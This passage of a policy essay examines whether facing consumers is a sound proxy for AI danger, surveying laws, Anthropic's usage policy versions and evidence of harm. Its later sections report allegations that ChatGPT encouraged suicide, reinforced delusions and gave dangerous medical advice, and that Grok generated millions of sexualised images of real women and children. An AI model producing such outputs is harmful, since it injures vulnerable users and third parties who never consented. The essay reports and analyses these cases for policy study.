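# Does facing consumers really track the danger of an AI deployment?

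## What "consumer-facing" means and how a proxy for danger is judged

An AI system is consumer-facing when members of the public use it directly for their own purposes, as with a chatbot on a phone or a shopping assistant on a retailer's website. Much AI is instead used in business deployment or internal use. In business deployment, organisations use AI in their own work and in dealings with one another. In internal use, AI developers run their own models in-house, whether or not they release them.

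Some laws and company policies put stricter duties on AI that deals with the public. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already required extra safeguards such as human oversight for legal, financial and employment-related uses. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited those requirements to outputs that are "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". Such a rule treats contact with the public as a sign of danger. How good a sign it is depends partly on what "consumer-facing" means, and people use the term in at least four ways.

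### Four meanings in one term

In the plainest sense, a system is "consumer-facing" if consumers operate it themselves. A teenager typing to a chatbot is operating it, but a patient whose doctor dictates notes to one is not. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, draws a similar line. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "deployer" as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". A travel agency that asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is therefore a deployer, but a family that does the same is not.

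Anthropic's 2025 wording defined "consumer-facing" by who sees the output. If a clerk at an insurance company has a model draft a letter refusing a claim, the customer who opens the letter is a member of the public reading the model's output, even though they didn't use the model themselves.

A system can also affect people who neither operate it nor see its output. According to the AI Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 13* page, use of a system may affect persons other than the deployer. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature goes further by defining "consumer" as any individual who lives in the state, whether or not they buy or use anything. The decisions it covers include those about jobs, housing, insurance and schooling.

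The last meaning is that the supplier offers the system to the public. The AI Act's nearest term, "making available on the market", covers commercial supply, paid or free, to households and companies alike. A product on open sale may have only business customers. A system built for a single hospital isn't offered to the public, though it may help decide a patient's treatment.

A job applicant may lose out because a program ranked the application low. The employer operates the program, a recruiter sees the ranking, and the vendor sells only to employers. The applicant's only connection with the system is being affected by it, so three of the four meanings exclude this deployment. On a plain reading, Anthropic's 2025 rule excluded it too, although employment was one of the subjects the rule named. The company's policy has since moved towards covering affected people. Anthropic's *2026 Usage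 Policy update* (2026) announced a new version that took effect on November 12, and the current text, *Usage Policy*, lists screening and ranking candidates among its high-risk uses. A qualified person must review such a recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person "who is the subject of a decision" must be told that AI played a part.

A hobbyist with a personal agent raises a different difficulty. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts through software tools or equipment. Individuals can install OpenClaw, the subject of InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), for themselves. *I Gave an AI Root Access to My Life* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes the rush to try it under its earlier name, Clawdbot, and the accompanying security worries. Root access is complete administrative control of a computer. The article,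 a magazine feature, does not measure how many people give an agent that much control, but the point here requires only that people can. Such a deployment is consumer-facing by any ordinary standard, because a member of the public operates the system and sees its output. Yet the agent may have as much authority, meaning what it is able and permitted to do without a person's approval, as one in a company's IT department. It may also harm third parties, people who neither use the system nor have a contract about it, such as friends whose private messages are on the machine. Because the hobbyist's use is personal, the AI Act's duties on deployers do not apply to it.

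### Danger, and what stands in for it

The danger of a deployment depends on how likely it is to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how many people it would reach. The AI Act's definition of risk covers the first two. The third appears in *Article 7*, which lists eleven criteria the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the list of high-risk systems. These criteria are a fair guide to what makes a deployment dangerous. They include how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it, whether the people at risk can realistically opt out, whether age or circumstances make them vulnerable, and how reversible the outcome is. None of the eleven concerns whether members of the public use the system.

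Most of this is hard to observe from outside, especially before something has gone wrong, so rules often rely on a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for the danger. A minimum driving age works this way, because a licensing office can check an applicant's age but not their maturity. In AI regulation, the best-known proxy is the computing power used to train a model. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper on regulating the most capable models, treats computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn only a proxy for risk.

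A proxy fails when it leaves out a dangerous deployment (a missed case) or includes a harmless one (a false alarm). Customer service chatbots and personalised product suggestions both face consumers but may be false alarms, since the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, lists them on its *Risk levels* page among applications that present no particular risks.

An example with invented figures shows how to count the two kinds of error. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI deployments, of which 600 face consumers. Sixty of the 1,000 are dangerous, and 24 of those 60 face consumers.

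| Invented example | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Rate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-facing | 24 | 576 | 600 | 4% |
| All others | 36 | 364 | 400 | 9% |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 6% |

A rule that covers only consumer-facing deployments catches 24 of the 60 dangerous ones, misses the other 36 (60%), and produces 576 false alarms. The rate of danger is 4% among the deployments it covers and 9% among the rest, so in this country facing consumers is a sign of relative safety. Choosing 600 deployments at random would catch 36 dangerous ones on average, 12 more than the rule does.

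The share of dangerous cases a rule catches can mislead unless it is compared with chance. If 36 of the 60 dangerous deployments in the example faced consumers, the rule would catch 60% of them. But 60% of all deployments face consumers, so the rate of danger would be 6% among both consumer-facing deployments and the rest, and the proxy would carry no information. To judge a proxy, one needs the rate of danger in both groups, and evidence about harm to consumers supplies only one of them.

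All this treats every dangerous deployment as equally bad. Weighting by severity can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that, in the original figures, each dangerous consumer-facing deployment causes 10 units of expected harm, each of the other dangerous ones causes 2, and the harmless ones cause none. The consumer-facing group then accounts for 240 units and the rest for 72. The rule still misses 36 of 60 dangerous deployments, but it covers 77% of the harm, and the average consumer-facing deployment is more than twice as harmful as the average deployment outside the rule (0.4 units against 0.18). With these figures, facing consumers indicates danger if the dangerous consumer-facing deployments are on average more than 2.25 times (9% divided by 4%) as harmful as the other dangerous ones.

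Severity can just as easily lower the share of harm that the rule covers. If one of the 36 missed cases caused 1,000 units of harm instead of 2, as a failure at a large utility might, the total would rise to 1,310 units and the rule's share would drop to 18%. When a few rare disasters make up most of the harm, the result depends almost entirely on whether the rule covers them, and a count of ordinary incidents is a poor guide to that.

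How much each error matters also depends on the duty that follows. Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at the start of a session or in the product's interface. This is easy to do, and 576 needless notices would do little harm. Having a qualified person review every recommendation is expensive, so 576 false alarms would be a serious objection to a rule requiring it. It also matters whether a proxy settles the question or only starts an inquiry. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls computing power a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter, to pick out models for closer study. That study can clear the false alarms, but it can't catch the missed cases because nobody looks at them again.

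### Three practical tests

A regulator wants a proxy that is practical to apply as well as accurate. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025 as the result of that study, includes a short and useful discussion of practicality. It deals with thresholds, which are rules that compare some quantity with a set value and put heavier obligations on whoever exceeds it. The report compares several kinds of threshold, recommends starting with one that fits the purpose of the policy, and then gives three practical considerations.

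Determination time is when the quantity first becomes known. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins. It can get test results only once the model exists, and the effects on society appear only after deployment. A company that knows early that a rule applies to it can prepare. Some duties also make no sense if a company learns too late that they apply. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules on handling training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns of them only after deployment.

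Measurability covers both how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. Without agreement, a rule can stall while the parties argue about which method to use.

External verifiability is whether outsiders can check the answer. They may be able to rerun a risk evaluation, but they might need to monitor the developer's computing resources to confirm training computation, and the size of a training data set may be impossible to observe from outside. Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated hiring tools, is hard to check because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that research has found this limits the law's effect. When an outsider finds no published audit, they cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has concluded that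 the law does not cover it, a problem known as null compliance.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote these tests for numerical thresholds on AI models, but they also work well for a yes-or-no feature of a deployment. Facing consumers does well on all three. A company usually knows while it is still designing a product whether the public will use it. Finding out requires no laboratory and little expertise. A journalist, a rival or an inspector can check by opening the website and typing a question. Few other features of an AI system are so easy to establish, which is surely part of the appeal.

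These marks need two qualifications. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know in advance whether a customer will build a public app or an accounting tool on it, so the customer, not the developer, can say early on whether the deployment is consumer-facing. More importantly, the good marks apply when "consumer-facing" describes who operates a system or whether it is offered to the public. They fall sharply if the term means "affects members of the public", which is the meaning closest to the harm but is hard to check. A job applicant, for example, cannot open a website to find out whether software ranked the application, which is very nearly the situation in New York.

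### Seven test cases

Any measure of danger looks good on examples that suit it. Fixing the set of examples before the comparison starts gives some protection against this. The seven deployments below differ in who uses them, what they can do and how far a failure would spread.

- A **companion chatbot used by teenagers** holds long personal conversations and can do nothing except talk. Its users' age makes them vulnerable in the sense of the AI Act's criteria.
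- A **supermarket recipe assistant** suggests meals from the ingredients a shopper enters. It is close to the German regulator's examples of harmless uses, though a bad enough recipe could make someone ill.
- A **coding agent with write access to a company's live database** can change or delete the records on which the business is running at that moment. Whether anyone can undo a mistake depends on the backups.
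- A **system that ranks job applicants** gives a recruiter an ordered list. It has no power to hire, but a recruiter may never read the applications at the bottom.
- A **system that adjusts controls in a water plant** changes pumps, valves and chemical doses without waiting for approval. Anthropic counts control of plant equipment as high-risk where a fault could injure workers or the public.
- An **unreleased model running experiments in a laboratory** writes and runs code on its developer's own computers. The developer is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and nobody outside it has access.
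- **One model on which hundreds of hospitals rely** is a shared dependency: many organisations use it at once, so a single fault can reach all of them together. Each hospital's own use may look modest.

The four meanings sort these cases very differently.

| Case | Do members of the public operate it? | Do they see its output? | Could a failure affect them? | Is it on offer to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
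| Companion chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | No | No | Yes, if the records concern them | Possibly |
| Applicant ranking | No | No | Yes | No |
| Water plant controls | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unreleased model | No | No | Possibly, if harm spreads beyond the laboratory | No |
| Shared hospital model | No | Sometimes | Yes | Possibly |

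If "consumer-facing" means that consumers operate the system, only the chatbot and the recipe assistant qualify, and a rule based on the term treats the recipe assistant more strictly than the controls of a water supply. If it covers any system whose failure could affect people, six of the seven deployments qualify, and the unreleased model may too. The second definition misses very few dangerous deployments, but it hardly distinguishes between deployments, so a regulator still needs another feature to decide which to inspect first.

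## Rules and policies that turn on facing consumers

China, California and the European Union have laws that impose duties when an AI system interacts with the public, but each law covers a different set of systems. Other lawmakers have used "consumer" for people who never interact with the system. Anthropic has changed the scope of its usage policy more than once, and comparing the versions shows which deployments a rule starts or stops covering when its wording changes.

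### Three laws about contact with the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are the clearest example, because whether they apply depends on the audience. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued them, and they took effect on August 15, 2023. Under Article 2, they cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content "to the public" in mainland China. The same article excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the domestic public. The April 2023 draft had no such exclusion. A bank in Shanghai therefore has no duties under the Measures if it only runs a model over its loan files, but it takes on a full set of duties if it offers the same model to its customers as a chatbot.

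Those duties include using lawful sources of training data, dealing with illegal content, running a complaints channel and guarding against over-reliance by minors. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Much of this concerns what people in China read and watch. Whether a service faces the public bears directly on that concern, since a text that nobody outside the company sees can't do much to public opinion, but it is a poor guide to other dangers. For example, the water plant from the test cases stays outside the Measures however badly its controls might fail, although other Chinese safety laws may cover it. The Measures also count companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface as providers, but leave unclear whether their business customers are part of "the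 public".

California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, is much narrower. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must keep and publish a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

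SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, "a business' operational purposes", internal research or technical help. It also excludes some video game characters and simple voice-activated speakers, which are plainly consumer products. So facing consumers is not enough to bring a chatbot under the law; it must also be able to keep up a relationship. Of the two test cases that consumers operate, the law covers the companion chatbot and, on any natural reading, leaves out the recipe assistant. Excluding business tools fits the law's purpose well, because the harm it addresses arises through conversation. But the exclusion applies only to bots that serve no other purpose, so a general assistant that people use for both spreadsheets and company is not clearly exempt.

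Article 50 of the EU's AI Act looks similar but applies more widely. Providers must design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Some systems used against crime are exempt. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would give some existing systems more time to comply with a neighbouring duty, on marking AI-generated content, but not with this one.

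A "natural person" is a human being, as opposed to a company. The term covers an accounts clerk who takes a call from a supplier's AI agent and an engineer typing to their own company's help desk bot, so Article 50 applies to dealings between businesses and within them. This duty only requires that the clerk be told the caller is a machine, and does not limit what the machine may do next.

### When "consumer" means more than a customer

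Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, defined a consumer as any individual who lives in the state, much as the Massachusetts bill does. It covered "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, schooling and health care. As passed, it required companies using AI for such decisions to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the system's impact and tell the people concerned. People turned down by an AI system could correct wrong data and appeal. The rejected job applicant was therefore a consumer under this act, despite falling outside three of the four meanings of "consumer-facing".

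Colorado's legislators moved the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, partly to give themselves another session to rewrite it. Whatever happens to the act's duties, its definition shows how broadly "consumer" can be defined. California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, uses the word in a similarly broad way. Since January 2023, it has given employees and job applicants the same rights as shoppers.

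The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also extended the word "consumer" to small businesses and non-profit organisations. In 2008, in the FTC's case against IFC Credit Corporation, a finance company that collected payments on telephone equipment leases, a federal court in Illinois accepted that both could be consumers under the agency's governing law. The FTC has since taken this approach to AI. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales and service calls, alleging that the company had misled small businesses about earnings and refunds. A rule that exempted all business-to-business dealings would have left those buyers out, though a florist who buys a phone agent may be no better able than a household to test the seller's promises.

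### Anthropic's usage policy, version by version

Anthropic's usage policy is a contract term, not a law, but it binds many deployments. According to *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), it applies equally to companies that use the Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Anthropic first added requirements for high-risk uses in 2024. *Updating our Usage Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) explains that some decisions organisations make with the help of its products "may have significant consequences for individuals" and require specialised expertise. Both reasons hold whether or not the individual affected sees the model's output.

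The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on June 6, 2024 listed seven high-risk uses: legal matters, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and the automatic generation of media content for publication. For these, Anthropic required disclosure of the AI's role and review by a qualified professional. The review requirement already depended partly on the audience. It applied to content or decisions provided to "consumers or the general public", but also to "decisions made about an individual", such as those an employer makes when screening résumés.

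The August 2025 announcement, with its limit to consumer-facing outputs, mentioned only the first. Anthropic called this a clarification, made because use of Claude had "expanded across enterprise use cases". That growth explains why the question had become pressing, but it is no reason to think that a loan applicant is safer when only the bank sees the output. The new version took effect on September 15, 2025, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, recorded its scope as "specific consumer-facing use cases that pose an elevated risk of harm".

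On a plain reading, the policy exempted a private ranking of job applicants, but a lawyer could have argued that the ranking was covered, because otherwise the policy's mention of employment would have served little purpose.

Anthropic published the current version on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12, according to the company's policy page. The high-risk requirements are no longer limited to consumer-facing uses and now apply to "anyone who uses our products" for either of two purposes.

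One is to produce a recommendation in any of eleven areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The human reviewer must have the power to change the recommendation, and must see it before anyone who might rely on it as advice does.

The other is to control hardware that acts on the model's outputs without human approval, where the equipment can do any of six things:

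- move through space that people share
- apply force that could injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems
- run industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public

Here Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also go into a safe state if it loses its connection to the model, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as speed, pressure or dose. These conditions concern authority and apply regardless of audience.

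Anthropic explains the 2026 update in general terms, saying that most of it clarifies existing rules and that Claude now does "longer, more independent work". Cornelißen reports that, according to the company, the high-risk duties have not changed and the policy now specifies when they apply. That fairly describes the review and disclosure duties, which closely resemble those of 2024, but the controls on physical equipment are new.

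Because the requirements apply whether or not a deployment faces consumers, a list of exclusions keeps them from covering everything. General information is exempt, as are wellness advice, internal drafts that are not the final recommendation, and business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual. Some exclusions depend on the outcome of a decision. Where the law permits, an insurer can pay a claim in full without human review, but a refusal or a reduced payment needs it. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience, so here being a consumer product helps exempt a deployment.

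Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the update also removed automatically generated content for publication from the high-risk list. An article on a public website is about as visible as an output can be, so whether the public will see an output no longer determines by itself whether review is required.

Applying the review and control requirements to the seven test cases shows what each change of wording did.

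| Case | June 2024 version | August 2025 announcement | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Only if it gives advice in a listed area | Only if it gives advice in a listed area | Only if it gives advice in a listed area |
| Recipe assistant | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | No | No | No |
| Applicant ranking | Yes | No, if only the recruiter sees the ranking | Yes |
| Water plant controls | No | No | Yes |
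| Unreleased model | No | No | No |
| Shared hospital model | Yes, for decisions about patients | Only where patients receive the output | Yes, for diagnosis, treatment or triage |

The rows that change are those in which a failure harms people who do not operate the system. The treatment of the two consumer products never changes, so in these cases the 2025 limit removed protection from others without making the rule more precise for consumers. The current version's high-risk requirements still do not cover a coding agent that wipes a company's records, because it makes no recommendation about an individual and moves no hardware, though the company remains responsible for what its agents do. No version accounts for how many hospitals depend on the same model.

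The wider scope makes compliance with Anthropic's policy harder to check, since a rejected applicant cannot know whether a qualified person really reviewed the ranking. Enforcement may therefore have to start from weaker evidence. Rijo notes that the company used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation, and now reserves it when it suspects one.

One duty in the policy still depends on facing consumers, the requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to "customer-facing chatbots", including any "external-facing or interactive AI agent". The current text covers consumer-facing chatbots and AI agents that communicate directly with "external users". A supplier's clerk could be an external user without being a consumer, so the duty may also apply to some dealings between businesses.

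### Which meaning each rule uses

These rules fall fairly cleanly under the four meanings set out earlier (consumers operate the system, see its output, feel its effects, or can obtain it on the open market), though several combine two meanings.

| Rule | What brings a deployment under it | Meaning of "consumer-facing" |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, Article 2 | A generative AI service for the domestic public | On offer to the public |
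| California's SB 243 | A companion chatbot available to users in the state | Operated by consumers, but only for one function |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with a human being | Operated or seen, by workers as well as consumers |
| Colorado's 2024 act | A consequential decision about a resident | Affects people |
| FTC practice | Unfair or deceptive dealing with a buyer | On offer, with small businesses among the buyers |
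| Anthropic, June 2024 | A listed use that advises the public or decides about an individual | Seen by people or affects them |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | A listed use with consumer-facing output | Seen by consumers |
| Anthropic, November 2026: high-risk uses | Advice to or a decision about an individual, or hardware that could injure | Affects people |
| Anthropic, November 2026: chatbot disclosure | A chatbot or agent in direct contact with outside users | Operated by consumers, and perhaps by other outsiders |

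Most rules that depend on direct contact either require a notice or regulate the conversation itself, and contact is nearly the right test for those purposes. For example, a person who never talks to a chatbot can't mistake it for a human. Colorado's drafters wanted to govern decisions, and they defined "consumer" so broadly that the law applies whether or not the person has direct contact with the system. Among these rules, only Anthropic's 2025 wording made the review of decisions about people's jobs and money depend on who saw the output, and the company dropped that condition after about fourteen months.

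## The argument for the proxy, and the evidence of harm to consumers

Anthropic offered little defence of its 2025 wording beyond the growth of business use. A better case exists, though, and parts of it appear in laws, lawsuits and the lobbying of software companies. It has five premises:

1. Exposure: the public is numerous, includes children and people in crisis, knows little about how AI products work, and has no power to bargain over their terms.
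2. Competence: an organisation that deploys AI can judge what it is buying and control how its staff use it.
3. Containment: when a business deployment goes wrong, the harm falls on parties who agreed to it and can enforce a contract.
4. Release: a model that its developer has not released cannot hurt the public, because the public cannot reach it.
5. Independence: failures in business deployments are separate and local, so one company's mistake stays with that company.

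The exposure premise is a reason to expect danger where a system faces consumers, while the other four premises are reasons to expect less danger in business deployment and internal use. The argument needs both parts, because if only the exposure premise holds, a regulator has good reason to cover consumer products but none to exempt everything else.

None of the five has to hold in every case. Some companies choose software poorly and some consumers are experts, but a proxy can still be useful as long as the average danger is clearly higher in the group it picks out.

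### Who makes the argument

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and AI agents to companies, has made a large part of the case for the proxy. In *Enterprise AI Needs a Nuanced Policy Approach* (2024), the company said that business systems typically run on curated data in "more controlled environments", and that their suppliers are subject to contracts and regular reviews. Consumers, by contrast, are only told what data a company will collect and cannot negotiate better terms.

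The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Salesforce, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a similar argument. Goodloe (2025), testifying for the group at a US Senate hearing on data privacy, said that "Not all companies are consumer facing" and that different companies need different safeguards. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), a letter opposing a Maryland bill on chatbots, applies the competence premise to AI. It argues that the company using a system is "generally best positioned to understand how the AI system is being used", because that company sees the complaints and arranges any human oversight. It adds that many everyday uses, such as forecasting supply problems or filling in forms for a person to check, pose few risks to individuals.

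Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to California's SB 243 while it was still a bill. CCIA (2025) warned that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot could cover tools for tutoring, mock interviews and customer service. The final law excludes customer service bots, which meets part of that objection.

Legislators have acted on the release premise. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system is put on the market or into use, except testing in real-world conditions. China's Interim Measures have a similar effect because they cover only services offered to the public. Both rules may reflect a wish to protect research as much as any belief that unreleased models are safe.

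The assumption that AI systems fail independently is usually unstated. BSA urged the European Commission to classify AI systems by what each one "is designed and used to do", which means assessing one system at a time. That makes sense if failures are separate, but it can miss a fault that many organisations share.

The business-software companies stop short of using the argument to ask for an exemption. In its Maryland letter, BSA asks for rules on systems that decide who gets housing, health care or a job, many of which are business deployments. BSA also concedes that a company can create significant risks by using a well-made system in the wrong setting, which counts against the competence premise.

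Salesforce has also argued the reverse. In its *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), two executives wrote that the stakes are "significantly higher in the enterprise realm", because business AI can affect whole organisations and industries while consumer AI "typically affects individuals". The two positions are compatible, since the earlier one was mostly about how likely harm is and the later one about how far it spreads. Danger depends on both, so the two positions don't settle which kind of deployment is more dangerous.

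### Distress among ChatGPT's users

The best figures on exposure come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users (about 560,000 people) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added together.

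The estimates are rough. OpenAI says such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the results a good deal, and that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

Still, the figures are strong evidence for part of the exposure premise. A tiny share of a very large public is a great many people, and some of them are talking to the product while in crisis. The figures are not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that 3.8 million American adults, about 1.5%, made a suicide plan in 2022, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in that position.

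The quality of ChatGPT's replies bears more directly on harm. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted, against 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI estimated that, in ordinary use, the update had cut the rate of inadequate replies on this subject by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. The number of people in crisis who received a bad reply is therefore unknown. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and newer models may do better or worse.

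In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because the software that rates messages had underestimated their severity. It also said it was working to keep the safeguards reliable in long conversations. A company has little reason to invent such failures, so its admission is better evidence than an opponent's claim, though it doesn't connect the failures to any particular injury.

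### What the lawsuits allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced users' delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider much the same claims. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight separate investigations that reached the same result.

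Families and individual users have sued too. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court had 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions, and who died in April 2026. His father said the family had not been worried about the technology. The family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation when the boy spoke of suicide.

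That remark illustrates the lack of information assumed in the exposure premise. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, headed its announcement with a complaint that OpenAI is "allowed to talk to children". The case also shows that it is hard to sort consumer products into harmless and dangerous in advance, because a homework helper can become a confidant without any change to the software.

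Other suits concern different kinds of harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The shooting's victims were third parties, so the harm that plaintiffs attribute to a consumer product does not always fall on its users.

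All of these are allegations. In San Francisco, the families say ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI says it is a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which they need to prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that OpenAI was careless. BSA opposes strict liability for AI generally, arguing that results depend heavily on how people deploy a system. With or without strict liability, the families have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death or injury, which is difficult when the user was already unwell. OpenAI's own account of safeguards that failed makes their claims only somewhat more plausible.

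Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, is closer to the companion chatbot, one of the seven test cases. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families have sued it over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one mother's claims go forward and treated the app as a product for that purpose. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused her son's death. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that the company later reached a mediated settlement with the family in a teenage suicide case, but a settlement doesn't establish the cause either.

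Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court it could no longer support the business in its present form because of high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the sale would not include the accounts of users under 18. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, so many of the remaining claims may never reach trial.

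*Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) finds that general American laws against unfair and deceptive practices probably cover a good deal of AI misconduct but require no audits or impact assessments in advance, so enforcement may begin only after someone has been hurt. That is another good reason to put duties on companion chatbots before the courts have decided who was to blame. It applies equally to other deployments that can do irreversible harm, whoever uses them.

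### The images made with Grok

The sexualised images made with Grok are the best-documented case of harm from a consumer product, because much of the evidence was public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Interest surged on December 31, after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

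Two groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used AI models to classify the images and people to check a selection of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, took a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's results.

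| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days from December 31 | 11 days from December 29 |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

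The two estimates are compatible, since CCDH covered more days and more kinds of people, and used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The figure for children is less certain than the total because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate measures how many images depicted a real person who had not consented, though the reporters found that Grok had altered pictures of both well-known women and apparently ordinary users of X.

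Users requested the images, xAI's model generated them, and Grok's account published them. On January 8, X limited image creation through that account to paying users, and the following week it said it would no longer accept requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app reportedly kept producing such images after the change (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The women who sued over the images are still waiting for a decision on their claims. A procedural ruling keeps their proposed class action going in California (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

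Grok counts in favour of the proxy, because a rule aimed at consumer-facing systems would have covered it. But the case fits the exposure premise badly. That premise is about customers who lack information and bargaining power, whereas Grok's users knew what they were asking for. The people harmed were third parties whose photographs were online. Telling users that they were dealing with an AI would not have protected those people.

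### Open access and misuse

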